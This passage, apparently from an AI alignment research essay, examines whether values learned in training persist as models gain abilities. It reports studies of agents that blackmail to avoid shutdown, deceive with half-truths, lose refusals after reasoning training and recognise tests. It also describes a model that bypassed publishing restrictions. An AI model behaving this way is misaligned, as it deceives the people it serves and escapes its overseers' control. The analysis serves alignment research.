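where the sum runs over all possible replies, R is the reward and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The factor p(y | x) means that a reply the model almost never gives has almost no effect. If the model hits on the half-truth once in a million attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that 100,000 sampled replies will include one.

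An ability may also be present but rarely used. If the model writes a half-truth once in a thousand attempts, the same 100,000 replies will contain about a hundred. If graders notice half of them, about fifty will receive a penalty and fifty will receive the same reward as the plain answer, so training will discourage half-truths only very weakly.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models may be a real example. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of their harmlessness training environments consisted of conversations without tool calls. The models could use tools, and when they acted as agents in fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. This is a company's diagnosis of its own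 models, and it doesn't separate a lack of safety training with tools from a lack of safety training on that kind of dilemma.

In the van example, the model gains the ability through capability training after value training. Later training doesn't have to damage values. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements to Claude's behaviour survived later reinforcement learning, and that behaviour kept improving. That is good evidence that a trained tendency can last. It is weaker evidence about which tendency the model has, since a tendency to avoid false sentences could last just as well as a tendency to avoid false beliefs.

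Finally, a model can do more after release without any change to its parameters, if users give it tools or more time to reason. Suppose only 1% of its first drafts contain an effective half-truth. A model that writes 100 independent drafts before choosing one will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Whether the model then sends that draft depends on its values. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites earlier work in which asking models to reason step by step made some of them more prone to deception. Those models are old, and some of the others showed no such increase, so the finding only shows that extra reasoning can change this kind of choice.

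### Selecting a policy without rewriting it

In the van example, value training shapes one tendency that later meets a new option. A related account starts from a model that already contains several tendencies, and training changes which one it expresses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

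π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

Each πᵢ is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every reply to a request. A conditional policy behaves differently on different kinds of request. The weights w add up to 1. In the idealised version, the policies stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes only the weights, through a score ηᵢ for each policy, with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ and the whole mixture earns R̄, its score changes at the rate

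dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

The researchers prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the best reward, the one with the larger starting weight pulls further ahead, because it produces more of the replies that earn the reward.

This second result bears directly on the van example. Suppose the model starts with weights of 50% on a policy of lying when it pays, 30% on avoiding false sentences and 20% on avoiding false beliefs. Lying earns 0 and the other two earn 1. Solving the equations gives these weights as training proceeds:

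| Lie when it pays | Avoid false sentences | Avoid false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 5% | 70% | 25% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |

No training example favoured the narrow tendency, but its lead grew from 1.5:1 to nearly 5:1. If avoiding false beliefs had started with the larger weight, it would have gained in the same way. So under these assumptions, whatever sets the starting weights, such as pretraining text about honesty, can matter more than the number of value-training examples. Real training also changes the policies themselves, and nobody knows how closely large models resemble such a mixture.

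To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, on two characters' answers to multiple-choice science questions. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt has tag A and refuses when it has tag B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Afterward, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with tag A, rewarding only correct answers.

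The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with tag A and fell from 40% to zero with tag B. The questions were identical apart from the tag, so harder science can't explain the drop. Training on tag B instead had the opposite effect. The researchers found the same pattern in three other models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. An earlier version of the paper, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is titled *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.

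The researchers put the failure into the model themselves, so the experiment shows that training can select a policy that behaves badly elsewhere, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often does. The tags are also visible in the text, whereas the van request doesn't change. A closer test would need policies that diverge when the model gains a new ability, which this experiment doesn't include.

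### Do capabilities generalise further than values?

Whether narrow tendencies are likely to prevail depends partly on an older dispute about whether AI capabilities generalise better than alignment. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2022 essay that they will. By alignment, he means the fit between a system's goals and what people want. He expects AI systems at some point to become good at fields far beyond their training, such as bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and predicts that goals that seemed fine in training will then turn out to be shallow.

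His main reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about apples. He compares accurate thinking to a well that systems slide into. But competent reasoning can serve almost any goal, and he sees no equally strong pull towards the goals developers want. A more capable system would also have reasons to get around its restrictions. For example, it could pursue almost any goal better if nobody shut it down.

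Soares draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and this gave humans desires for food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented condoms. This shows that a process can select for one outcome and produce creatures that want something else. The analogy is weaker as a forecast because developers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead, explain what they want and correct mistakes on purpose. Soares accepts that developers have these advantages but doubts that current methods make enough use of them.

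*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire AI, contrasts mistakes in calculation with flaws in values. A model might learn from flawed data that answers involving logarithms nearly always start with a 2. When it relies on that habit, its code fails or its bridge design doesn't hold up, so it has a reason to find the mistake. Another model might learn to be nice but also to make people depend on it. If it notices the second desire, it will judge that desire by the values it already has, and no failed calculation will show that anything is wrong. Similarly, if the half-truth in the van example works, the seller gets a better price and the model has no sign of a problem.

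The essay allows that a model might correct itself if it wanted to have the values its developers intended, but the developers would first have to instil that desire. People also sometimes discover that someone has misled them, and developers can use their complaints in later training. This provides some outside feedback on the model's values, but it comes late and only from people who notice.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Developers can often make a usable reward model, which scores other models' answers, by adding a small component to a large model. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Adults rarely fail because they mistake bad situations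 for good ones; more often, they don't know what they want or can't achieve it.

Millidge also points out that caution is a workable response to doubt about values, since a system can treat an outcome it is unsure of as bad. The model drafting the van reply could give the plain answer whenever it wasn't sure whether a sentence would mislead. Doubt about how to do something has no such simple remedy. He expects language models to learn human values with almost no extra training as they learn to predict text, because people write about their values constantly.

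The van example supports part of this. To mislead the buyer with true sentences, the model has to predict what she will infer, so it also knows that the half-truth would deceive her. It therefore gains the ability to cause the harm and an understanding of that harm at the same time. But judging is less easy than Millidge's general argument implies, because a grader that can't make the same prediction will miss the problem.

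Soares and Millidge disagree largely about how much a system's understanding of human values will govern what it does, rather than whether it will have that understanding. Soares expects models to answer moral questions well and says in advance that such results shouldn't reassure anyone. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in a system that combines planning with learned habits, and he warns that a strong model trained directly against a weaker reward model could exploit that reward model's flaws.

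### From understanding a value to acting on it

A model can have the relevant information and fail to use it even when no moral question is involved. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that move around simple grid worlds. The agents often represented their surroundings and the worth of each possible move more reliably than they acted on that information.

Several studies have compared the values a model states with the advice it gives or the actions it chooses. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4o mini had the highest score, 0.653. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used everyday dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. The study asked models which of ten broad values, such as security or achievement, the advice should encourage, then had them write the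 advice with and without explicit reasoning first. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning lowered the agreement between stated values and replies in three of the four models and raised it in the newest one. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean bad behaviour. A model might say that advice should encourage security and then write a good reply that never mentions it, which would count as a mismatch. The automated judge that labelled the values also agreed only moderately well with human annotators. The study is decent evidence that explicit reasoning doesn't automatically make a model's reply reflect its stated values, but it provides little evidence about how often models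 knowingly do something wrong.

The agents in the simulated office come closer to that. Of the 41 that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and the other 21 had read the fact that contradicted it. In 18 of the 20 cases, the agent then argued itself out of its doubt. One agent reasoned that calling its employee "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, then decided it was "not a lie".

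Taraz and colleagues also told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf. In a test with five models, 30 of 100 agents made false claims with this instruction and 28 did without it. Misdirection with true statements occurred in 34 cases with the instruction and 38 without it. A model that took the rule literally should have made fewer false claims, and a model that took it broadly should have reduced both. Neither clearly happened, so the lack of a stated rule doesn't explain the deception. Either the agents failed to apply the rule to what they were saying, or other aims outweighed it.

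Another of their experiments gave an agent an excuse to use. A colleague offered a movable appointment at the same time as the meeting the employee wanted to avoid, so the agent could accept it and then truthfully say she was busy. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. This is consistent with the idea that an easy way to mislead with the truth brings out behaviour that other situations don't. But the excuse runs also had stricter confidentiality instructions, and Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern, deceiving in every main run and rarely using the excuse.

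Results from Anthropic are more encouraging for Millidge's side. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. In the tests, the model faced a dilemma itself, as an agent that could achieve its goal by unethical means. It misbehaved in 22% of tests before the training and about 1% afterwards. The training used 3 million tokens of advice data, whereas getting the same improvement from scenarios closely resembling the tests took about 85 million. Training a model to explain good conduct can therefore change what it does, even when the training texts look quite unlike the tests. But the model already had the abilities it needed for these tests, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave with abilities it acquired later.

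### What repeated value training can fix

Developers repeat value training for each new model, often with better data, so one might expect the van problem to disappear at the next release. If a new model can already write half-truths when its value training begins, it will produce some during that training, and good graders can penalise them. This objection is serious, and for some routes it is correct.

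| Route | Does repeating value training close it? |
|---|---|
| The ability was absent | Yes, if the new training comes after the model has gained the ability and gives it reason to use it |
| The ability was present but rarely used | Only if developers add examples that call for it |
| Capability training came later | Only if more value training follows it |
| Tools, longer reasoning or more time at deployment | Only as far as developers include those conditions in training |

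The next model will have the same gap if developers still train values first and abilities afterwards. They can deal with this by alternating the two kinds of training, or by doing some value training at the end.

The problem with short, easy examples is harder to notice because a new round of value training can reuse them and still look complete. Claude 4 had its own value training, but the researchers found that it contained too little of the kind of work the models would do as agents. More recent training included harmlessness requests with tool definitions, which reduced bad behaviour in the agent tests.

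An explanation based only on abilities doesn't easily account for that fix. The added tools were of no use for the requests, which were otherwise unchanged, so the model didn't have to practise using them. The tools made the prompts look more like an agent's prompts, and the researchers also varied the instructions more. Unfamiliar text may therefore have caused some of the original failure, and an input-similarity metric could have detected it.

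Retraining on the failures that developers happen to find can leave others in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme version of the problem, with policies that answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. None of the policies they built into the model answered 2027 questions, so the result illustrates a possible failure without showing that it's likely.

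Repeating value training with poor graders can make things worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured paltering, or misleading people with true statements, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, the training raised both paltering, by 57.8%, and evaluators' satisfaction. On two other benchmarks, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. The models could already palter and did so often enough to receive feedback on it, but the feedback favoured it. For the van reply, graders would need to see the seller's notes and ask what the buyer would believe after reading each draft.

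Even careful value training at the end of development can't cover everything that happens after release. A company might connect the model to its sales records and let it work on a negotiation for a week, giving it many more chances to learn what a buyer will infer. Developers can include long tasks and a wide range of tools in value training, but customers will keep building combinations that developers never tried.

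## What do experiments show about values when abilities or demands change?

To test the van example directly, researchers would need to give two copies of one model the same value training, one before it had learned to predict what readers infer and the other afterwards, and then bring both to the same level of ability. If the first copy wrote more half-truths in reply to familiar requests, its inability to predict readers' inferences during value training would be a likely cause.

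None of the experiments below does all of this. They change the text, the task's demands or the model's abilities, often more than one at once, so their results could have other explanations. The model may have forgotten part of its value training or reacted to an unfamiliar format. A long task gives it more chances to go wrong, and on a hard task it may be unable to do the right thing.

### Stories about AI systems before reasoning training

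In OpenAI's midtraining study, the model's abilities grew after the attempt to shape its values. The researchers compared three copies of the model: one trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems, one trained on documents about badly behaved ones, and one trained on neither. After the same reasoning training, all three scored similarly on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

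The tests closest to the documents were multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems with an opportunity to misbehave. Some of these questions had been used to write the documents, and others came from a textbook on AI safety. The copy with the good documents did best and the copy with the bad ones did worst, though the gaps were smaller on the textbook questions. During reasoning training, the bad-document copy's score rose and later fell back, although OpenAI's overall conclusion is that the harm from the bad documents tends to disappear.

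The researchers also ran seven chat tests, including a deception test based on real ChatGPT conversations and a test that gave the model a strong motive for blackmail. The good and bad documents led to similar behaviour on five of the seven. The good documents gave better results on blackmail, but the bad ones gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test.

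In the agent tests, the model could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The good documents led to the best behaviour on two tests, covering collusion between agents and falsified logs, but the worst on a third that involved checking long documents.

The content of the documents had already stopped mattering much in chat, where the demands were probably lower, so this result may not mean that values failed to carry over to more demanding work. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour later. The change of format may also explain the result, since the model had read about AI systems and now had to act as one. Another possibility is that reasoning training overwrote what the documents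 taught. To check this, the researchers would have needed a copy of the model that read the documents after its reasoning training.

The study also found that behaviour improved on every chat test except blackmail as reinforcement learning went on, even though the training environments covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. This is evidence against the view that more capability training always makes values worse. However, the models had no ordinary safety training to lose, and some of the improvement may come from understanding the test questions better. OpenAI also didn't control for the possibility that a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

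### The same examples, two sets of values

Some developers write a document, called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour it describes.

Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might have these preferences because they like affordable things or American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different specs. One spec explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic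 and cultural questions.

The copies started from the same model and were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the difference must come from the earlier documents. This supports one premise of the van example, that training examples can leave a model's values undetermined. But neither copy gained a new ability between training and testing.

A second experiment tested agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Each fine-tuning conversation had one message and one reply. After training on both the spec documents and the conversations, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the spec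 documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

This is a good example of values carrying over. Unlike a short conversation, the test requires the model to read a long series of messages, use tools and notice an opportunity that nobody points out. To act well, the model also has to accept its own replacement. Both the text and the demands therefore differed from the fine-tuning examples, and the model still behaved much better.

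The models could already do the email work, since they often misbehaved competently before the training, but the conversations hardly exercised those abilities. The experiment doesn't cover abilities a model acquires later. The spec and the test were also both about self-preservation, so the documents were close to the test in topic even if the conversations were far from it in form.

Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With 80,000, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, even without the spec documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning. So the model didn't need to practise agent work during value training to behave well in this test. The test's novel demands gave developers good reason to check the model's behaviour, but not to expect it to be bad.

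The spec's content also mattered. With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Explaining the reasons behind the rules lowered this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules lowered it to 12%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 6% with rules alone, 0% with explanations, and 2% with more detailed rules.

Documents worked much better here than in OpenAI's study, but the two results don't conflict, because any of several differences between the studies could matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the intended behaviour, while OpenAI followed its documents with reasoning training and no safety training. OpenAI's documents were also about fictional AI systems and did not explain principles for the model itself. However, the spec experiment included no long stage of capability training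 between value training and the test, and that stage matters most for the van example.

### Do refusals survive reasoning training?

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave models the same 313 plainly harmful requests, taken from the StrongReject benchmark, before and after training on reasoning. Another language model rated each answer from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), with a threshold of 2 for counting it as harmful. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. After harmless training on subjects such as mathematics and code, the reasoning versions gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%.

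The models came from several developers and ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on worked solutions, some with reinforcement learning, and some with both. For the s1.1 models, about 1,000 training examples were enough.

This case resembles the van problem in that the requests were the same before and after. It differs because refusing a plainly harmful request takes little ability, and models practise it a great deal in value training. The novelty score of such a request should therefore be about zero, and the working definition would miss this failure just as an input-similarity metric would.

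A more likely explanation is that the training weakened the models' tendency to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Better arithmetic seems unlikely to open new options in a conversation about an unrelated crime, so interference between the mathematics training and the safety training is a simpler explanation.

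Forgetting here could mean losing the knowledge of what is harmful or losing the tendency to act on that knowledge. The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's experiments apparently kept the knowledge but lost some of the tendency. When asked, they still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. This is weak evidence by itself, because all the requests were harmful and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. But in more than 85% of the cases in which a model reasoned its way into helping, it had first acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal.

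In the model Yong and Bach examined most closely, internal activity associated with compliance was already higher at the last token of the request, before the model began to reason, which points to a general shift towards compliance. The shift was easy to reverse. When the researchers included 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance.

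Reinforcement learning may increase harmfulness less than imitation does. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with the models they started from. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average change was −0.019, which is indistinguishable from no change. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.828 in two models that had learned by imitating worked solutions.

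Their theory offers a reason. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is one way of working through a request x, g(r) is its chance of earning the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

p*(r | x) = p₀(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p₀ describes the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A harmful request has no checkable answer, so every r earns the same reward of zero and the probabilities stay as they were. The weakness of this argument is that the formula treats each request separately. A real model uses the same parameters for mathematics and for harmful requests, so training on one can change its replies to the other.

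The average for reinforcement learning also partly reflects where the models started. Three of the six models trained this way started from pretrained models, which had less safe behaviour to lose. One of these pretrained models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest test set. After reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 53% in one version and 38% in another, which lowered the average.

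A fairer comparison uses the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The second column pools the four smaller test sets, using the rates Cho and colleagues published for each.

| Model | Largest set (1,000 prompts) | Other four sets (418 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before further training | 9.9 | 9.6 |
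| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B, after imitation | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| s1.1-32B, after imitation | 50.3 | 29.2 |

Reinforcement learning did much less harm than imitation, but it raised the rate on the largest set by about six points, too large a rise to attribute to chance. The rate did not rise on the other sets.

Both studies found that imitation training makes models less safe, and both included models from the s1.1 series. Their results on reinforcement learning differ, because Yong and Bach also saw large increases in harmful answers from models they list as trained by reinforcement learning alone. The studies used different starting models, prompts and definitions of a harmful answer, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Both results have limited practical importance for current commercial models, because developers usually do more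 safety training after or alongside reasoning training.

A harmful request can also demand more of a model by leaving its goal unstated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that safety-trained reasoning models with 7 billion parameters refused harmful goals stated outright but did so less reliably when they had to infer the goal. These failures may reflect limited ability as much as values, because a model that hasn't inferred the harmful goal has no reason to refuse the request.

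### Learning to recognise a test

Capability training can teach a model to notice when researchers are testing it. This matters because a model might learn to behave well only when it expects someone to check. That tendency looks the same as behaving well everywhere until the model can tell tests from ordinary use.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI ran the same alignment tests on o3 at different points in its capability training, before any safety training, and read the model's reasoning. The share of answers in which o3 said that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability.

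They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task when the task doesn't mention this. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test, and longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario about falsifying logs, for example, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to holding the text fixed while a model's abilities grow. The model's view of its situation changed while the prompts stayed the same. In one scenario, the model answered questions after learning that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. Its references to being in a test increased during training, but not in a second version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. The increase therefore depended on what the model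 stood to gain or lose, which a measure of how test-like the wording is would miss.

Misaligned behaviour did not increase with this awareness. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during capability training but ended close to where it started. The rate was high throughout, as one might expect before any safety training.

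OpenAI's alignment training came later, when o3 could already reason about tests. Its effects varied widely across scenarios. The table gives the percentage of answers for o3 late in capability training and for the version OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| The model records readings above a limit and could falsify the log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| A high score on a quiz would block the model's deployment | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
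| A coding task is impossible and the model could claim success | 62.1 → 58.3 | not reported |

The first row shows a large improvement, though OpenAI can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped mentioning it. Both rates rose in the second row. Value training after capability training therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every situation, even when the model already has the relevant ability.

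Newer models also seem better at recognising tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, then asked 12 models which were which. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance level. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. For Anthropic's models, scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

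Agent tasks made up 44% of the records from ordinary use but only 24% of the tests, so a model that simply guessed "test" for every chat would have an AUROC of about 0.60. The models did much better, so they must have used other clues. One unwanted clue was the style of the model that wrote each record from ordinary use. In a separate experiment, that style accounted for about 11% of the variation in answers. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't correct for this.

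Models from different years differ in their data and training as well as in their abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend with size, in which models' ability to detect tests increases with their size according to a power law. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six models studied represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently in their internal activity.

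None of this shows that a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model may never consider the question unprompted. In recent samples of ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Still, test recognition makes good results harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Test recognition may also partly explain the low rates of misbehaviour in the email experiment.

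### More time to go wrong

Models have also begun to work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of one such model, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During the trial, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access to it.

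In one case, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to publish on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to stop it from publishing there. In another case, it kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a security check blocked its first attempt.

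Earlier models had given up on publishing when they met the restrictions. They may have stopped because they lacked the ability or persistence to continue, and might have published if they could. This fits the idea of a middle range, in which a stronger model succeeds at something a weaker one would harmlessly fail to do. But persistence is partly a tendency, not just an ability, so the new model's values may also have differed. The conflicting instructions also make it hard to tell exactly what the model was trying to do when it published.

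A long task raises the chance of trouble even if neither values nor abilities change. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps, independently each time. The chance of at least one such action in a task of n steps is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is 0.2% for 20 steps and 39% for 5,000. A developer who tested only short tasks would probably see no problem and might later conclude that the model's values had changed.

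Forgetting within a task is another possible cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the new model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. So at least some of the trouble was a failure of ability that looked like a failure of values. OpenAI doesn't report how much each cause contributed, and incidents without a comparison group can't show it.

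### Reward models in 2023

The difficulty of separating ability from values is not new. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, and then tested them on different kinds of instruction. They built 69 such distribution shifts. To allow for limits of ability, they used a measure called elicitation:

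elicitation = S / T

Here S is the model's accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, and T is its accuracy after training on the new task itself, which is an estimate of what the model can do. After training on Python problems, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model judged responses to US history questions with 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation, so it used most of its ability on a task with very different text.

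Small additions to an instruction caused more errors. In one simplified example, the model is told to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capital letters, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward model often preferred the response that broke the instruction to earn the money. It had been trained on ordinary instructions, where a good response also resembles what a helpful person would write, and it had apparently learned some of the wrong features.

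Lack of ability explains little of this. T was close to 100% for most shifts and barely correlated with how well the model generalized. Larger models did better on shifts between very different tasks, but on average no better on shifts designed to expose wrong lessons.

GENIES is therefore early evidence that distance between texts is a poor guide to whether what a model learns will carry over. It doesn't support using demand levels instead, because noticing an offer of $100 takes little ability. Demands did change between easy and hard versions of the same visual puzzles, and a model trained on the easy ones scored 75% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. These reward models were also small by today's standards, and Clymer and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to models that write their own answers.

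### What each study varied

The table leaves out differences the researchers did not intend. "Same" means they used the same or very similar inputs before and after training.

| Study | Text | Demands | Abilities | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, midtraining | Increasingly unlike the documents | Probably higher in agent tests | Grew after the documents | Effect of the documents' message faded |
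| Li, Wichers and colleagues, cheese | New subjects | About the same | Fixed | Values followed the spec |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues, email agent | New format | Higher | Fixed | Misbehaviour fell to 5% and 7% |
| Yong and Bach | Same | Same | Reasoning training added | Harmful answers rose from under 5% to 60–95% |
| Cho and colleagues | Same | Same | Reasoning training added | Little average change after reinforcement learning, large rise after imitation |
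| *RefusalGuard* | Same | Same | School mathematics added | Refusals weakened |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Varied | Higher when the goal was implicit | Fixed | Refusals less reliable |
| OpenAI, test recognition | Same | Same | Grew during capability training | Mentions of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues | Similar records for all models | Same | Differed between models | Newer models recognised tests better |
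| OpenAI, long tasks | Uncontrolled | Higher | Higher than in earlier models | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed |
| Clymer and colleagues | Varied | Varied in some shifts | Fixed, with some comparisons by size | Good transfer between distant tasks, poor transfer on targeted tests |

No study in the table matches inputs for similarity and compares models that differ only in the abilities they had during value training. The refusal studies keep the text the same and add abilities, but refusing the requests takes little ability. The email experiment raises the demands, but the model could already meet them when its value training began. None of the studies measured exercised levels, so there is still no direct evidence on whether a gap between those levels and a task's demands predicts how a model will behave.

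## Can a better representation close the gap?

An embedding that recorded which abilities a text requires, instead of what the text is about, would place the two round-table problems far apart and the reworded text close to its original. Cosine similarity wouldn't prevent this, because it only measures the angle between the vectors it is given. The failures described so far could therefore come from poor embeddings. Kim and colleagues found some information about difficulty even in a model's ordinary embeddings, so a method designed to extract it might do much better.

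As an objection to similarity metrics in general, this is correct, because demand ratings can themselves serve as a similarity metric.

### Demand distance is a kind of similarity

Sixteen demand ratings make a vector with sixteen coordinates, and one can measure the distance between two such vectors just as one would with embeddings. The working definition of capability-relative novelty already does something like this. Take all the demand profiles in which no demand exceeds its exercised level. They fill a box, B, and

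N(x) = min over z in B of ( max over j of |dⱼ − zⱼ| )

This is the distance from the input's profile to the nearest point of the box, measured as the largest difference on any one scale. In the invented example of the tenant's letters, the letter that pressures the landlord had demands of 3, 2 and 3, while the exercised levels were 1, 2 and 2. The nearest point of the box is its corner (1, 2, 2), so the distance is 2, which matches the earlier novelty score.

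Measuring to the box makes the distance one-sided. The letter about the shower, with demands of 1, 1 and 1, is easier than the letters the model practised, and its distance from the box is zero. But it is a distance of 1 from the corner, so it would be scored as slightly new under an ordinary symmetric metric.

Similarity can therefore measure this kind of novelty in principle. The remaining objection is partly the empirical claim that the general-purpose embeddings in common use poorly represent the demands an input places on a model. Better embeddings could make that claim false.

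The other surviving claim is logical, and no embedding can overturn it. Let φ be any function that turns a text into a vector. If a request x also appears word for word in the value-training data, then

distance( φ(x), φ(x) ) = 0

The seller's request in the van example is such a case, so the metric misses the model's new ability to predict what the buyer will infer. The exercised level depends on what the model did with its training examples as well as on their text, so it can reflect this change, provided annotators also rate the demands of the half-truth.

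### Searching by theorem instead of topic

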